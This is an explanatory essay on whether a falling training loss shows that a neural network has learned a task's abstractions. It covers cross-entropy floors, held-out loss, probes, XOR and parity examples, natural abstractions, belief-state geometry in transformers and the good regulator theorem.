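# Does a falling training loss show that a neural network has learned the abstractions a task requires?

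## What a loss measures, and what an abstraction is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters. It takes an input, such as a photograph or the opening words of a sentence, and produces a prediction. Training searches for parameter values that lower the loss, a single number that measures the error in the network's predictions. When the loss falls, people often conclude that the network has learned the structure underlying the task, such as the grammar of a language or the rules of the game behind a list of moves. That conclusion infers the network's internal structure from its prediction error, and both concepts need careful definition.

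The usual way to lower the loss is gradient descent. The computer runs the network on a batch of examples, averages the loss over them, and works out for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter alone went up a little. This list of slopes is the gradient. Each parameter then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle starts again with another batch. In symbols,

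θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, and η for the step size. Nothing in the loop mentions grammar or rules. The loop simply runs very many times. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, released the complete training record of a language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Theirs has 1.61 billion parameters and took 80,957 steps, most of them on batches of about 4.7 million tokens.

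### Cross-entropy and its floor

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is p, the loss on that token is −ln p nats. This is 0.69 nats when p is 0.5, 0.11 when p is 0.9, and 4.61 when p is 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these values over all tokens. For a text of two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, it is 0.40 nats.

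Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. Here the perplexity is about 1.5, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among one and a half equally likely options. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post of November 2026, treats loss and perplexity as equivalent. If the loss is calculated with base-2 logarithms, its unit is the bit, which equals 0.69 nats. Some researchers divide the total loss by bytes of text instead of tokens, because different models split text into tokens differently.

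Even a perfect predictor has an average loss above zero when the next word is uncertain. Suppose "she ordered a cup of" is followed by "tea" nine times in ten and by "coffee" otherwise. The table gives the average loss of three models that assign different probabilities to "tea" and the remainder to "coffee".

| Probability given to "tea" | Average loss (nats) | Excess over the best possible |
|---|---|---|
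| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.470 | 0.145 |

The best model is the one whose probabilities match the true frequencies, and it still pays 0.325. Overconfidence costs it, as does vagueness. The general statement takes one line of algebra. Write p(x) for the true probability of an outcome and q(x) for the model's. Since −ln q(x) equals −ln p(x) plus ln[p(x)/q(x)], averaging over outcomes that follow p gives

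expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term, H(p), is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable they are to someone who knows the true probabilities. It does not depend on the model, so training can reduce only the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This term measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The split holds for any kind of sequence. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) gives the same derivation for models of particle jets, with the entropy as the "irreducible" loss.

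So the loss has a floor, the lowest value any predictor could reach, and for most data it is above zero. A loss value is hard to interpret without knowing the floor. Researchers can calculate it when they write the program that generates the data. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained networks to fill in missing tokens in three artificial datasets and found floors of 3.196 nats for sentences from a random grammar, 3.758 for the output of a chain of hidden states, and 1.865 for text sampled from another language model. A loss of 3.2 would therefore be nearly perfect on the random-grammar sentences but poor on the language model's text.

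Nobody knows the floor for natural text. One way to estimate it is to take the lowest loss that any existing model has reached. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) does this and gets 0.71 bits per byte, but by the equation above that is only an upper bound. The other way is to fit a curve to many training runs and extrapolate. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, get 1.25 nats per token this way from 35 observations. This is a long extrapolation, since their models with about 170 million parameters still had losses near 3.9. Donaghy and colleagues tried to find a floor in the loss curve of their own run and concluded that 400 billion tokens of training did not identify one. OpenAI does not know the entropy of its main evaluation data either. When a loss curve flattens, the curve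 alone therefore doesn't show whether the network has nothing left to learn or has stopped learning before that point.

What counts as random also depends on how much computation the observer has, a point central to the theory in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). A good pseudorandom generator turns a short secret seed into a long string of ones and zeros. A predictor with unlimited computing power could try every seed, find the right one and predict the rest of the string exactly. Any predictor that has to finish in a reasonable time does no better than guessing, and its loss stays at 0.69 nats per digit. So the lowest loss a given network can reach in practice may be well above the theoretical minimum.

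### Training loss and held-out loss

Training loss is the average loss over the data the network trains on, and gradient descent works by lowering it. Held-out loss is the same average over data kept back from training, much as a fresh exam tests pupils on questions whose answers they haven't seen. A large network can memorise even randomly assigned labels, so a low training loss on its own is weak evidence that the network has learned the abstractions a task requires.

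Large language models mostly avoid this problem, and *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) explains why. If each text is used only once in training, a new batch has not yet affected the parameters, so it serves as held-out data. The loss on the batch varies by chance, but on average it equals the held-out loss, and each step of gradient descent follows a noisy estimate of the held-out loss's gradient.

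On a second pass through the training data the argument fails, because the network has already been trained on the texts used to measure its loss. A network then gets the lowest training loss by giving probability 1 to whatever came next in the training text. It has learned that this particular customer ordered coffee. Its training loss can fall below the entropy of the source, towards zero, while its predictions about new customers get worse. The lower bound from the previous section applies only to the held-out loss.

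Training loss and held-out loss stayed close in OPEN-1B, which was trained in a single pass through 89% of its data, with no document repeated. The final training loss was 2.60 and the final held-out loss was 2.58. At the milestones that Donaghy and colleagues list from 50 billion tokens onward, the two were never more than 0.1 apart. The training loss rose and fell as the mix of texts in the batches changed, while the held-out loss, which was always measured on the same texts, fell at every milestone. The model may still have seen near-duplicates, because the team did not remove them between two of its web collections. Duplicates are common in web text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another openly documented model, found that exact copies made up 67% of the filtered web pages.

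Deliberate repetition is also more common than it was. In 2023, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues) reported that most large language models had trained for a single epoch, which is one full pass over the data. It also found that a few more epochs do little harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. Since then, the models in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) have made four passes over about 570 billion tokens, and the Olmo 3 team has allowed roughly four to seven repeats of any one kind of text. Saying that a model sees each text about once is therefore a simplification, though a fairly harmless one at these counts.

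With more repetition, training loss and held-out loss diverge. Yang and colleagues trained models on collections of 10 to 100 million tokens. Held-out loss reached its lowest point after 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. The rise can be large on very small collections. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), a model with 336 million parameters trained for 32 epochs on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text, and its held-out loss rose from 4.89 around the fifth epoch to 7.61 at the end. Larger models reach the turning point sooner on the same data. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, and the best number of epochs dropped from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion.

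Held-out loss is a better warning sign than the gap between the two losses, which can also mislead. When Chai and Xiong replayed each chunk of data several times in a row instead of spreading the repeats out, the gap in loss between unseen and already seen text almost vanished, but held-out loss rose by as much as 0.46 bits per byte.

### Abstractions, and how to look for one

An abstraction is a summary of the input that keeps what matters for a range of predictions and drops the rest. When a shopkeeper adds up a basket of groceries, the running total is an abstraction of the items so far. The shopkeeper can use it to work out what the customer owes, how much change to give, and whether a ten-pound note will cover it. The total leaves out the order of the items and the colour of the packets. The definition requires a range of predictions because a summary that served for only one answer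 would be hard to distinguish from that answer.

A useful abstraction need not appear anywhere in the process that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. This rule produces recognisable objects, including small patterns that travel across the grid. A predictor with unlimited computing power could apply the rule cell by cell without any concept of an object, but one with less would benefit from learning which kinds of object there are and how they move. Whether an abstraction is useful therefore depends on how much computation the predictor can do.

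The shopkeeper might keep the total on an abacus or in pencil on a paper bag. The beads and the pencil marks are different representations of the same total. In a network, the representation of an input is the pattern of internal activity that encodes it. OPEN-1B has 24 layers, and each outputs 2,048 numbers for every token. Neither the individual numbers nor combinations of them are labeled with what they represent.

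Researchers therefore train a probe, a small model that tries to predict a chosen quantity from the network's internal numbers. In the abacus example, the probe is a bystander who compares the beads with the final bills and eventually learns to tell the total from the beads alone. Liu and colleagues used probes with their artificial grammar, which gave them the true structure of every sentence. They froze the network and trained only a simple linear classifier on its representations to recover symbols in the sentence's grammatical tree. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, if the shopkeeper taps the counter once per item, a bystander could learn to guess the total from the taps, even though they play no part in the sum.

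Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular part of itself. Researchers remove or overwrite that part, for instance by setting some of the internal numbers to zero, and see what the network can no longer do. Similarly, if someone jogs a shopkeeper's abacus halfway through a sum and the bill comes out wrong, the shopkeeper was relying on the beads. A correct bill is harder to interpret, because the shopkeeper may have been adding in their head or using both methods at once.

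A shopkeeper could also manage without computing a total. Suppose the regular customers buy the same thirty baskets every week, and the shopkeeper has memorized the price of each, so every bill is correct. Checking the bills from another ordinary week, the equivalent of testing on held-out data, would find no errors because the baskets are the same. But if a new customer brings a different basket, the list has no price for it. That basket is out of distribution, meaning that it comes from a different pattern of inputs than the one that produced the training data. The memorized list is a shortcut, a rule that predicts well on the training distribution without the abstraction and fails when the distribution changes.

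Cross-entropy depends on a model only through its output probabilities, so two networks that give the same probabilities on the same data get the same loss, however they compute them. Finzi and colleagues use the area under the training curve, above its final level, as a rough estimate of how much structure a network has absorbed, but this doesn't identify which structure. The claim that a network has learned a particular abstraction is about its internals. A low loss could support that claim if there were reason to think that no network of that kind could have scored so well without the abstraction.

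## What it means for a task to require an abstraction

Whether the shopkeeper has to add depends on how many different baskets customers bring and how many basket totals the shopkeeper can memorise. If customers only ever bring the same thirty baskets, memorising the totals is enough. If every customer brings a different basket, and there are far more possible baskets than anyone could memorise, a week of correct bills is good evidence that the shopkeeper is adding. To apply the same reasoning to a network, we need a figure for how well a predictor could do without the abstraction.

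### The cost of lacking an abstraction

Take a class of predictors, for example all networks of a certain design and size, and pick out those that do without some abstraction A. Each of them has an expected held-out loss. The cost of lacking A is the lowest of these losses minus the loss floor:

cost = (lowest loss in the class without A) − floor

A task requires A, for that class and at a given level of loss, if no predictor in the class reaches that level without A. One inference follows about any network in the class:

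if held-out loss < floor + cost, the network has A

Every predictor in the class that does without A has a loss of at least the floor plus the minimum extra loss from doing without A, so a network with a lower loss cannot be one of them.

To use the inference, a researcher needs to know the best loss available without A, which is the sum of the floor and the cost, but doesn't need to know the two separately. If the estimate of this loss is too high, the researcher can credit a network with an abstraction it lacks, whereas an estimate that is too low only makes the test harder to pass. The researcher therefore needs a lower bound on the cost, but theorems often give upper bounds. In *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*, Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder (2025) prove upper bounds on a closely related quantity, the best expected loss from a degraded version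 of the input minus the best from the full input. This difference is never negative, since degrading the input cannot help, but an upper bound only limits how large it can be and doesn't guarantee that it is above zero.

The class of predictors matters just as much. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define a quantity as the lowest expected log loss that any member of a permitted family of predictors can reach, and prove that enlarging the family never raises it. So a threshold calculated for a small family may be too high for a network that belongs to a larger one. The network could then get below the threshold by a method that the calculation left out.

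The last step is to decide which predictors count as not using A. This is the hardest step, even in a very small example.

### Three bits

Suppose a program writes blocks of three bits. The first two are fair coin flips, and the third is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. A predictor receives the bits in order, with the start of each block marked.

The coin flips are unpredictable, so the lowest expected loss on each is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A predictor with the XOR rule has zero loss on the third bit and averages (0.693 + 0.693 + 0)/3 = 0.462 nats per bit, the lowest possible average. A predictor without the rule has to guess the third bit as well, so it averages 0.693. Lacking XOR therefore raises the loss by 0.231 nats per bit.

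Reading only one of the first two bits doesn't help predict the third, which is still 1 half the time whatever that bit is. As Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) explain in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, the extra log loss from lacking a piece of information is its conditional mutual information with the outcome. This is the average amount by which the information would reduce the uncertainty left by everything else the predictor has. For a predictor that already has the second bit, the first removes all 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the third, or 0.231 nats per bit averaged over the three-bit block.

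Some half measures do help, however, if they involve both bits.

| What the predictor does for the third bit | Loss on the third bit | Average loss per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores at least one earlier bit | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Checks only whether both earlier bits are 1 | 0.477 | 0.621 |
| Copies the first bit if the second is 0, otherwise guesses | 0.347 | 0.578 |
| Applies XOR with 90% confidence | 0.105 | 0.497 |
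| Applies XOR with certainty | 0 | 0.462 |

The predictor in the second row does not compute XOR. It gives a 0 when both bits are 1, and otherwise puts the chance of a 1 at two thirds. Yet its loss of 0.621 is well below 0.693. So 0.693 is the right threshold only if "doing without XOR" means ignoring at least one of the two bits. Ruling out the partial rules as well requires a threshold of 0.578 or lower, and cruder or finer approximations can have any loss down to the floor. A network with a held-out loss of 0.60 must combine the two bits somehow, but whether it "has XOR" depends on which threshold one chooses.

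A high loss also does not show that the abstraction is missing. A network could apply XOR perfectly but be overconfident about the coin flips, always giving 0.9 to one side. Its loss would average 1.204 nats on the flips and 0.803 overall, which is worse than that of a predictor that gives every outcome a probability of 0.5.

Finzi and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to a real use of the inference. They generated sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, where each symbol's probabilities depended only on the symbol before it. They gave the network a table of these probabilities with the entries for some symbols removed. A network could use the table where it is complete and the overall frequency of each symbol elsewhere. It would predict better if it estimated the missing entries from the pairs of symbols seen so far in the sequence. Finzi and colleagues calculated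 the loss for both methods. The network's loss first reached the higher level and fell to the lower one by the end of training, so the network cannot have been relying on the table and overall frequencies alone. This result rules out only one rival method. Ruling out every method that doesn't estimate the missing entries would require knowing the best loss any of them could achieve.

### When a lookup table is enough

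A predictor could also handle the three-bit blocks with a four-row table that lists the third bit for each pair of earlier bits. There seems to be no difference between having this table and having XOR. The four rows are the XOR rule written out in full, and they cover every possible input, so no new case could distinguish the table from the rule.

The answer is clearer for longer strings. The parity of a string is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, so XOR is parity for two bits. A parity table has 1,024 rows for ten bits and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 bits, which is nearly 10²¹ rows for every parameter in OPEN-1B. The rule for computing parity starts with 0 and flips it whenever the next bit is 1, and it hardly grows as the strings get longer.

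The change from one regime to the other is abrupt. Consider a predictor that stores the answers for a billion strings and guesses at the rest. With 30-bit strings the list covers 93% of all inputs, and the average loss on the parity bit is only 0.048 nats. With 40-bit strings it covers less than 0.1%, and the loss is back at 0.69. Ignoring part of the string doesn't help either, since the parity of the whole is a coin flip to any predictor that misses a single bit. A network of ordinary size with a low held-out loss on the parity of random 100-bit strings must therefore be computing something, because almost every string it meets is new. (That loss has to be measured on the parity bit itself. Averaged over all 101 bits, the cost is only 0.007 nats.)

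Freeborn (2026) turns this contrast into a criterion in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. Borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Freeborn counts a pattern as real if some finite description of it is shorter than a case-by-case list of the data and supports predictions much better than chance. A system that only memorises has no such description and so does not understand the pattern, while systems that compress more and predict over a wider range understand it better. On this view the four-row table is a borderline case because there is almost nothing to compress. The criterion also seems right for long parities, although they may have several short descriptions. A network could flip a running parity at each 1, or it could count all the 1s and check at the end whether the total is even.

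### Requirement depends on computing power

For long parities, a limit on storage made the rule necessary. Limits on computation can do the same, but without any limits, hardly any abstraction would count as required. An abstraction is a summary of the input, so a predictor that has the whole input already has all the information in the summary, and the mutual-information formula gives a penalty of zero for lacking it.

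Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted coded message. It is readable in principle but close to noise for any realistic reader, like the output of a pseudorandom generator. Decoding the message adds no information in the classical sense, but it greatly lowers the loss that a predictor with limited computation can reach. An abstraction is useful for the same reason. It puts information the predictor already has into a form it can use with the computation available.

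In Conway's Game of Life, the limit is on the number of steps. According to *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026), a cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on now, or if exactly two are and the cell itself is already on. Predicting one step ahead therefore takes only counting. Predicting 100 steps ahead takes much more work, because a cell's final state can depend on any of the 40,401 cells in the surrounding square, and calculating it directly takes about 1.3 million applications of the rule.

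Some patterns can be predicted with much less computation than running the rule at every step. A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. To predict a lone glider 100 steps ahead, a predictor only has to recognise it and move it 25 cells along that diagonal. Finzi and colleagues therefore expect a predictor with limited compute to learn about objects, including what happens when they collide. A predictor with enough compute to run the rule can be just as accurate without the concept of a glider.

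Finzi and colleagues do not prove that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this kind of emergence, and they expect a proof to be difficult. Even a proof that a limited predictor needs some description that saves computation would not show that it needs *gliders*. The predictor might instead store the futures of common patches of the grid without grouping cells into moving objects.

Finzi and colleagues also experimented with a simpler system called rule 54, a single row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained some models to predict a much later row directly, and others to write out the intermediate rows first. They compared the models by the total length of a description of the model plus the data as the model encodes them. At low training budgets the direct models had the shorter total. Beyond a certain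 budget the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and the part of the description taken up by the model itself, which they call epiplexity, dropped sharply. Their explanation is that the step-by-step models had found the bare rule, while the direct models had been learning about moving patterns and collisions. The crossover fits this explanation well, though description lengths can't confirm its details. More computing power can evidently remove the need for abstractions that were worthwhile on a smaller budget. Finzi and colleagues think this is unusual, and that with natural data a larger budget will normally reveal more structure.

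The forum discussion under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a post about whether AI systems will share human concepts, contains an extreme thought experiment. Wentworth imagines an AI that models the whole world directly in terms of quantum fields. Its model contains human concepts because it includes simulated humans, but the AI doesn't reason with those concepts. The discussion then turns to predicting the next word of a philosopher's book. Such a system could physically simulate the philosopher and output the word the simulated philosopher writes next. Since the text alone would not reveal the philosopher's exact physical state, the system would presumably have to simulate every state compatible with the text so far and weight the results. Its loss would be as low as possible, and it would never need a concept such as "argument" or "belief".

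If the class of predictors includes this one, a predictor can lack any human concept without predicting worse, so no loss, however low, would show that a network has one. The inference can still work for real networks because, as the participants agree, the simulation is computationally out of reach. Wentworth makes the same point in an earlier post, *Alignment By Default*, about simulating a forest molecule by molecule. The simulation can do without the concept of a tree because it constantly passes around huge amounts of information. Real systems have far less capacity, so Wentworth expects them to use summaries. To the extent that a task requires an abstraction, it does so because of limits of this kind.

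One commenter asked why this should matter if the simulator's behaviour is just as good. The reply was that the two kinds of predictor could behave differently when there is no real philosopher to simulate, for instance if someone asks whether the philosopher would have approved of a plan they never saw. The answer would then depend on whatever stand-in for approval the system had learned in training. Another participant thought this sounded like an ordinary failure to generalise, and it does resemble the shopkeeper's trouble with a new basket. But it also gives a practical reason to care about how a network reaches its predictions as well as how good they are.

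### Behaving, encoding and using

Saying that a network has an abstraction can mean three different things. The weakest is that the network behaves as if it had the abstraction, meaning that its outputs match those of a predictor that computes it. The second is that the network encodes the abstraction, so that a probe can recover its value from the internal activity. The third is that the network uses the abstraction, meaning that its outputs depend on the encoded value and overwriting that value changes them.

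A small network described in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025) shows the difference between the first claim and the third. It learned the one-step rule of the Game of Life perfectly, using 336 active logic gates that take in a 3 × 3 patch and output the next state of the middle cell. When the researchers ran it repeatedly on a larger grid than the one used in training, gliders moved across the grid as they should. So the network predicts gliders correctly, and an observer can easily find them in the grid. But the gates don't use the concept of a glider, because their output for a given patch is the same whether or not the patch belongs to one.

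A system can also encode information without using it. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) compares two systems that each contain one bit of information about a yes-or-no outcome, enough for a suitable predictor to get every case right. A probe would succeed equally well on both, even though one system makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time.

A network may encode more than its next prediction requires. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on a continuous stream of the three-bit XOR blocks. Nothing in the stream marks where a block begins, so an ideal predictor has to track the probability of being at each point in the process. There are 36 possible sets of these probabilities, called belief states, and many of them give the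 same probabilities for the next bit. A linear probe recovered the belief states from the activity of all the layers together. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely followed the distances between the ideal states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed the differences in next-bit probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore encoded distinctions that didn't affect its next prediction but would matter for later ones. The probe results don't show how much the network used these distinctions.

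The loss depends only on a network's outputs, so by itself a low loss supports only the claim about behaviour. A conclusion about the internals also requires a fact about the class of predictors, as parity illustrates. Suppose a predictor reads a string one bit at a time and its memory state is all it keeps of the earlier bits. If two openings of the same length, one with an odd number of 1s and one with an even number, leave the memory in the same state, the predictor gives the same probabilities for both, whatever the ending. The right answers are opposite, so its loss on the parity bit averages at least 0.693 nats over the pair. A predictor of this kind with a loss near zero must therefore almost always keep odd and even openings apart in its memory, and its final answer must depend on the difference, so it both encodes and uses the running parity. This argument does not apply to a transformer,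 which can look back at the whole string when it answers, so the same low loss would not show whether it ever keeps a running parity.

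## The argument that training forces a network to learn what it cannot do without

If a network's held-out loss is lower than any predictor without an abstraction can reach, the network has the abstraction, regardless of how it was learned. People often want the stronger conclusion that training will *produce* the abstraction, because a network without it keeps incurring extra loss. The argument for this has three premises.

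1. Lacking the abstraction costs loss.
2. Training moves towards lower loss whenever it can.
3. Whatever removes the cost is the abstraction.

Suppose a language model is learning to predict sentences such as "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". If it ignores whether the subject is singular or plural, it will divide its probability between "is" and "are", which raises its loss at every such verb. Gradient descent lowers the loss where it can, so it should push the model towards tracking the subject's number.

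Any of the premises could be false. Such sentences might be too rare for errors on them to add much to the training loss, or gradient descent might never find the improvement. The model might also learn to make the verb agree with the first noun, which would remove the extra loss in the example but lead it to predict "are" instead of "is" after "beside the keys the lamp".

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

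The best-known informal version of the argument is Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which underlies the forest example in *Alignment By Default*. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a later critique, summarises the hypothesis as the claim that the world contains low-dimensional summaries that capture the information relevant for prediction, and that a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge on them. These systems include people and neural networks.

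The main reason to expect convergence is that most details have no predictable effect far away. A sailor a mile from another ship needs to know its course and speed, but not where its passengers are sitting. Almost anyone else in the area would need to know the same things, whatever their aims. So different observers have reason to keep track of the same few quantities and ignore the rest.

Whether a low loss shows that a network has learned a natural abstraction depends on what "natural" means. In a weak sense, a natural abstraction is one that would be useful to many systems. In an intermediate sense, it is one that local search processes, such as evolution and gradient descent, tend to find. This excludes useful abstractions that local search cannot reach, but may include some that a system could do without. In a strong sense, it is one that a system must have to do certain tasks, so a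 low enough loss on those tasks shows that the system has it. Only the strong sense supports an inference from the loss alone, and it may cover little more than basic notions such as "discrete object".

Wentworth and David Lorell later gave the idea a mathematical form in *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*. A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly. In a room with a hundred slightly inaccurate thermometers, the temperature is a natural latent because it has two properties. Someone who already knows the temperature can't use one thermometer's reading to better predict another's, since their errors are independent. And anyone can estimate the temperature from any large group of the thermometers.

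Suppose a network reads fifty of the thermometers, condenses the readings into a summary, and predicts the other fifty from that summary alone. Suppose also that either group of fifty is enough to work out some quantity R exactly. A perfect prediction would then rule out any readings that imply the wrong value of R. The network could not do this if its summary were the same for two different values of R, so the summary must determine R. With real thermometers the conclusion is only approximate, because no finite number of readings fixes the temperature exactly. If each has a typical error of 1 degree, fifty readings fix it to within about 0.14 degrees.

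Critics of Wentworth's programme accept that most possible summaries are useless and that no sensible system would learn them, but they doubt that the theory shows much more. The theorems they examined held in infinite limits, whereas real systems are finite. The theorems also didn't address how a system would encode an abstraction internally, and the critics found few experiments. Wentworth agreed with the points about limits and encoding, and later said the finite case had turned out harder than expected.

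They disagreed more over the choice of variables. The hundred readings could also be written as their average plus 99 differences from the first thermometer. No information is lost, but the differences don't depend on the temperature. Only the average now carries information about it, so by the redundancy test the temperature is no longer natural. Wentworth answered that physics supplies a preferred way of dividing up the world, into neighbouring patches of space. The critics replied that physicists often find it reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, which is not a division into patches.

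This is less of a problem for a particular network, because the training data fix which variables it takes as input and which it predicts. But it matters for the claim that the network will learn the abstractions people use. In the discussion under *natural latents the concepts*, one commenter raises a related worry that the theory may be circular. The commenter notes that thermodynamics began with puzzling observations about heat and arrived at its abstractions later, and says that starting from "dogs are things" and working backwards seems less objective.

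### Why a good predictor must tell histories apart

The theory of optimal prediction gives a more exact version of the argument. Suppose two histories are equally common, and the next symbol is A with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. A predictor that treats the two histories alike must give A the same probability after both. The best single probability is 0.5, which makes the average loss 0.368 nats higher than the true probabilities would, as in the tea and coffee example. For any two equally common histories, the increase is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the two true distributions to their mean, which is above zero whenever the two distributions differ.

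An optimal predictor can therefore merge histories only if they lead to the same predictions. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that began with the study of chaotic systems, groups all histories that give the same probabilities for the *entire* future. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) recounts that the theory calls these groups causal states, and that reinforcement learning researchers arrived at much the same idea with predictive state representations. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any function of the history that predicts every feature of the future as well as the whole history does.

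When a process with hidden states generates the data, a predictor can use its probabilities for those states as a belief state. Let η be the list of probabilities. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the chance that the process, when in state i, emits symbol x and moves to state j. After seeing x, the predictor should update its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

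Here **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing x. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for longer futures. Multiplying η by the tables for a future sequence, and then by **1**, gives the probability of that sequence without any other information about the past.

Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Suppose a predictor starts reading at an unknown point. If it sees 01, the next bit must be the random one, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it sees 10, it could be at either of two points in the cycle, and the next bit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two histories therefore give the same prediction for the next bit, but not for the one after. If the next bit is 0, the sequence is now 010 or 100, and 010 is always followed by 0 while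 100 is always followed by 1. A predictor whose memory had merged the two histories would predict the first bit equally well but would then have to guess the second.

Like the argument about running parity, this one doesn't apply to a transformer, which could compute the distinction from earlier symbols only when a prediction depends on it. Yet the transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on XOR blocks encoded distinctions that were needed only to predict later bits. One likely reason is that later positions in a transformer use the internal activity at earlier ones, so training on later symbols also shapes that activity.

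Shai and colleagues' best-known experiment used a process with three hidden states and three symbols. Drawn as points in a triangle, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers looked for this fractal in the last layer of a trained transformer, which has 64 numbers for each position. They used linear regression to find the two-dimensional slice that best matched the beliefs, and the fractal appeared in it.

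A regression on 64 dimensions might find a pattern that isn't there, so they ran several checks. The fractal remained when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. The pattern also emerged gradually during training and was more faithful when the loss was lower.

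This experiment is weaker evidence for belief states than the one with XOR blocks. In the three-state process, the distances between beliefs closely match the distances between next-symbol probabilities, so a network that represented only its next prediction could show much the same fractal. In the XOR experiment, the two sets of distances differ, and the last layer alone was not enough to recover the belief states. This fits the theory, since by the last layer a network can drop distinctions that don't affect the next symbol.

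*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the result to open-source language models that were given data from hidden-state processes only in their prompts. Linear probes recovered the belief states, and changing the corresponding activity changed the models' predictions. These interventions may have worked by altering the part of the belief that determines the next-token prediction. When the researchers altered the rest of the belief and kept the next-token prediction the same, they could still detect the change in other layers. It is unresolved whether the models use this extra information for later predictions.

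Belief states support the claim that a network must make certain distinctions to eliminate the extra loss, but they don't determine how the network represents those distinctions. It can scramble the probabilities in any reversible way without losing information. A full belief state also contains every distinction that matters for predicting the future, which may be far more than a person would include in a concept.

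### Regulators and world models

An older, similar claim about control comes from the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, where a regulator is anything that acts to keep some outcome steady. The theorem itself is much weaker. According to *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), it shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, meaning it always responds to the same state in the same way.

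That function may be trivial. Suppose a skipper wants to keep a boat in place, and the anchor holds in any wind. The best policy is to drop the anchor whatever the wind. This policy is a deterministic function of the wind, so it meets the theorem's condition, but it contains no information about the wind.

Richens and Everitt get a stronger conclusion by requiring the agent to perform well under many changes to its environment. They describe the environment as a network of variables that cause one another. The agent makes a single decision that doesn't affect those variables, and its payoff depends on both the decision and the variables. It also knows what each change is, such as forcing one variable to take a certain value. Their main theorem is that if the agent decides optimally under every such change, and under every random mixture of them, an observer can reconstruct the causal network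 from the agent's decisions alone. The reconstruction covers all the variables that influence the payoff. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except some where probabilities happen to cancel exactly.

The proof relies on finding the mixtures at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a shopkeeper stocks either umbrellas or sun hats. Umbrellas earn £10 more if it rains, and hats earn £10 more if it doesn't. An observer wants to find p, the chance of rain when something forces the wind to blow from the sea. If p is 0.3, hats earn £4 more on average when the wind is forced. In a mixture where rain is certain with probability q and the wind is forced otherwise, umbrellas become the better choice once 10q exceeds 4(1 − q), which happens at about q = 0.286. An observer who sees the shopkeeper switch at that point can work backwards to find that p is 0.3. The same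 method gives the chance of rain when something forces the barometer to read low. If forcing a low reading doesn't change the chance of rain, the barometer doesn't cause rain.

Real agents are not optimal, so Richens and Everitt also allow for regret, the shortfall in expected payoff compared with the best possible decision. When regret is small, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to it, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. They also prove that, conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

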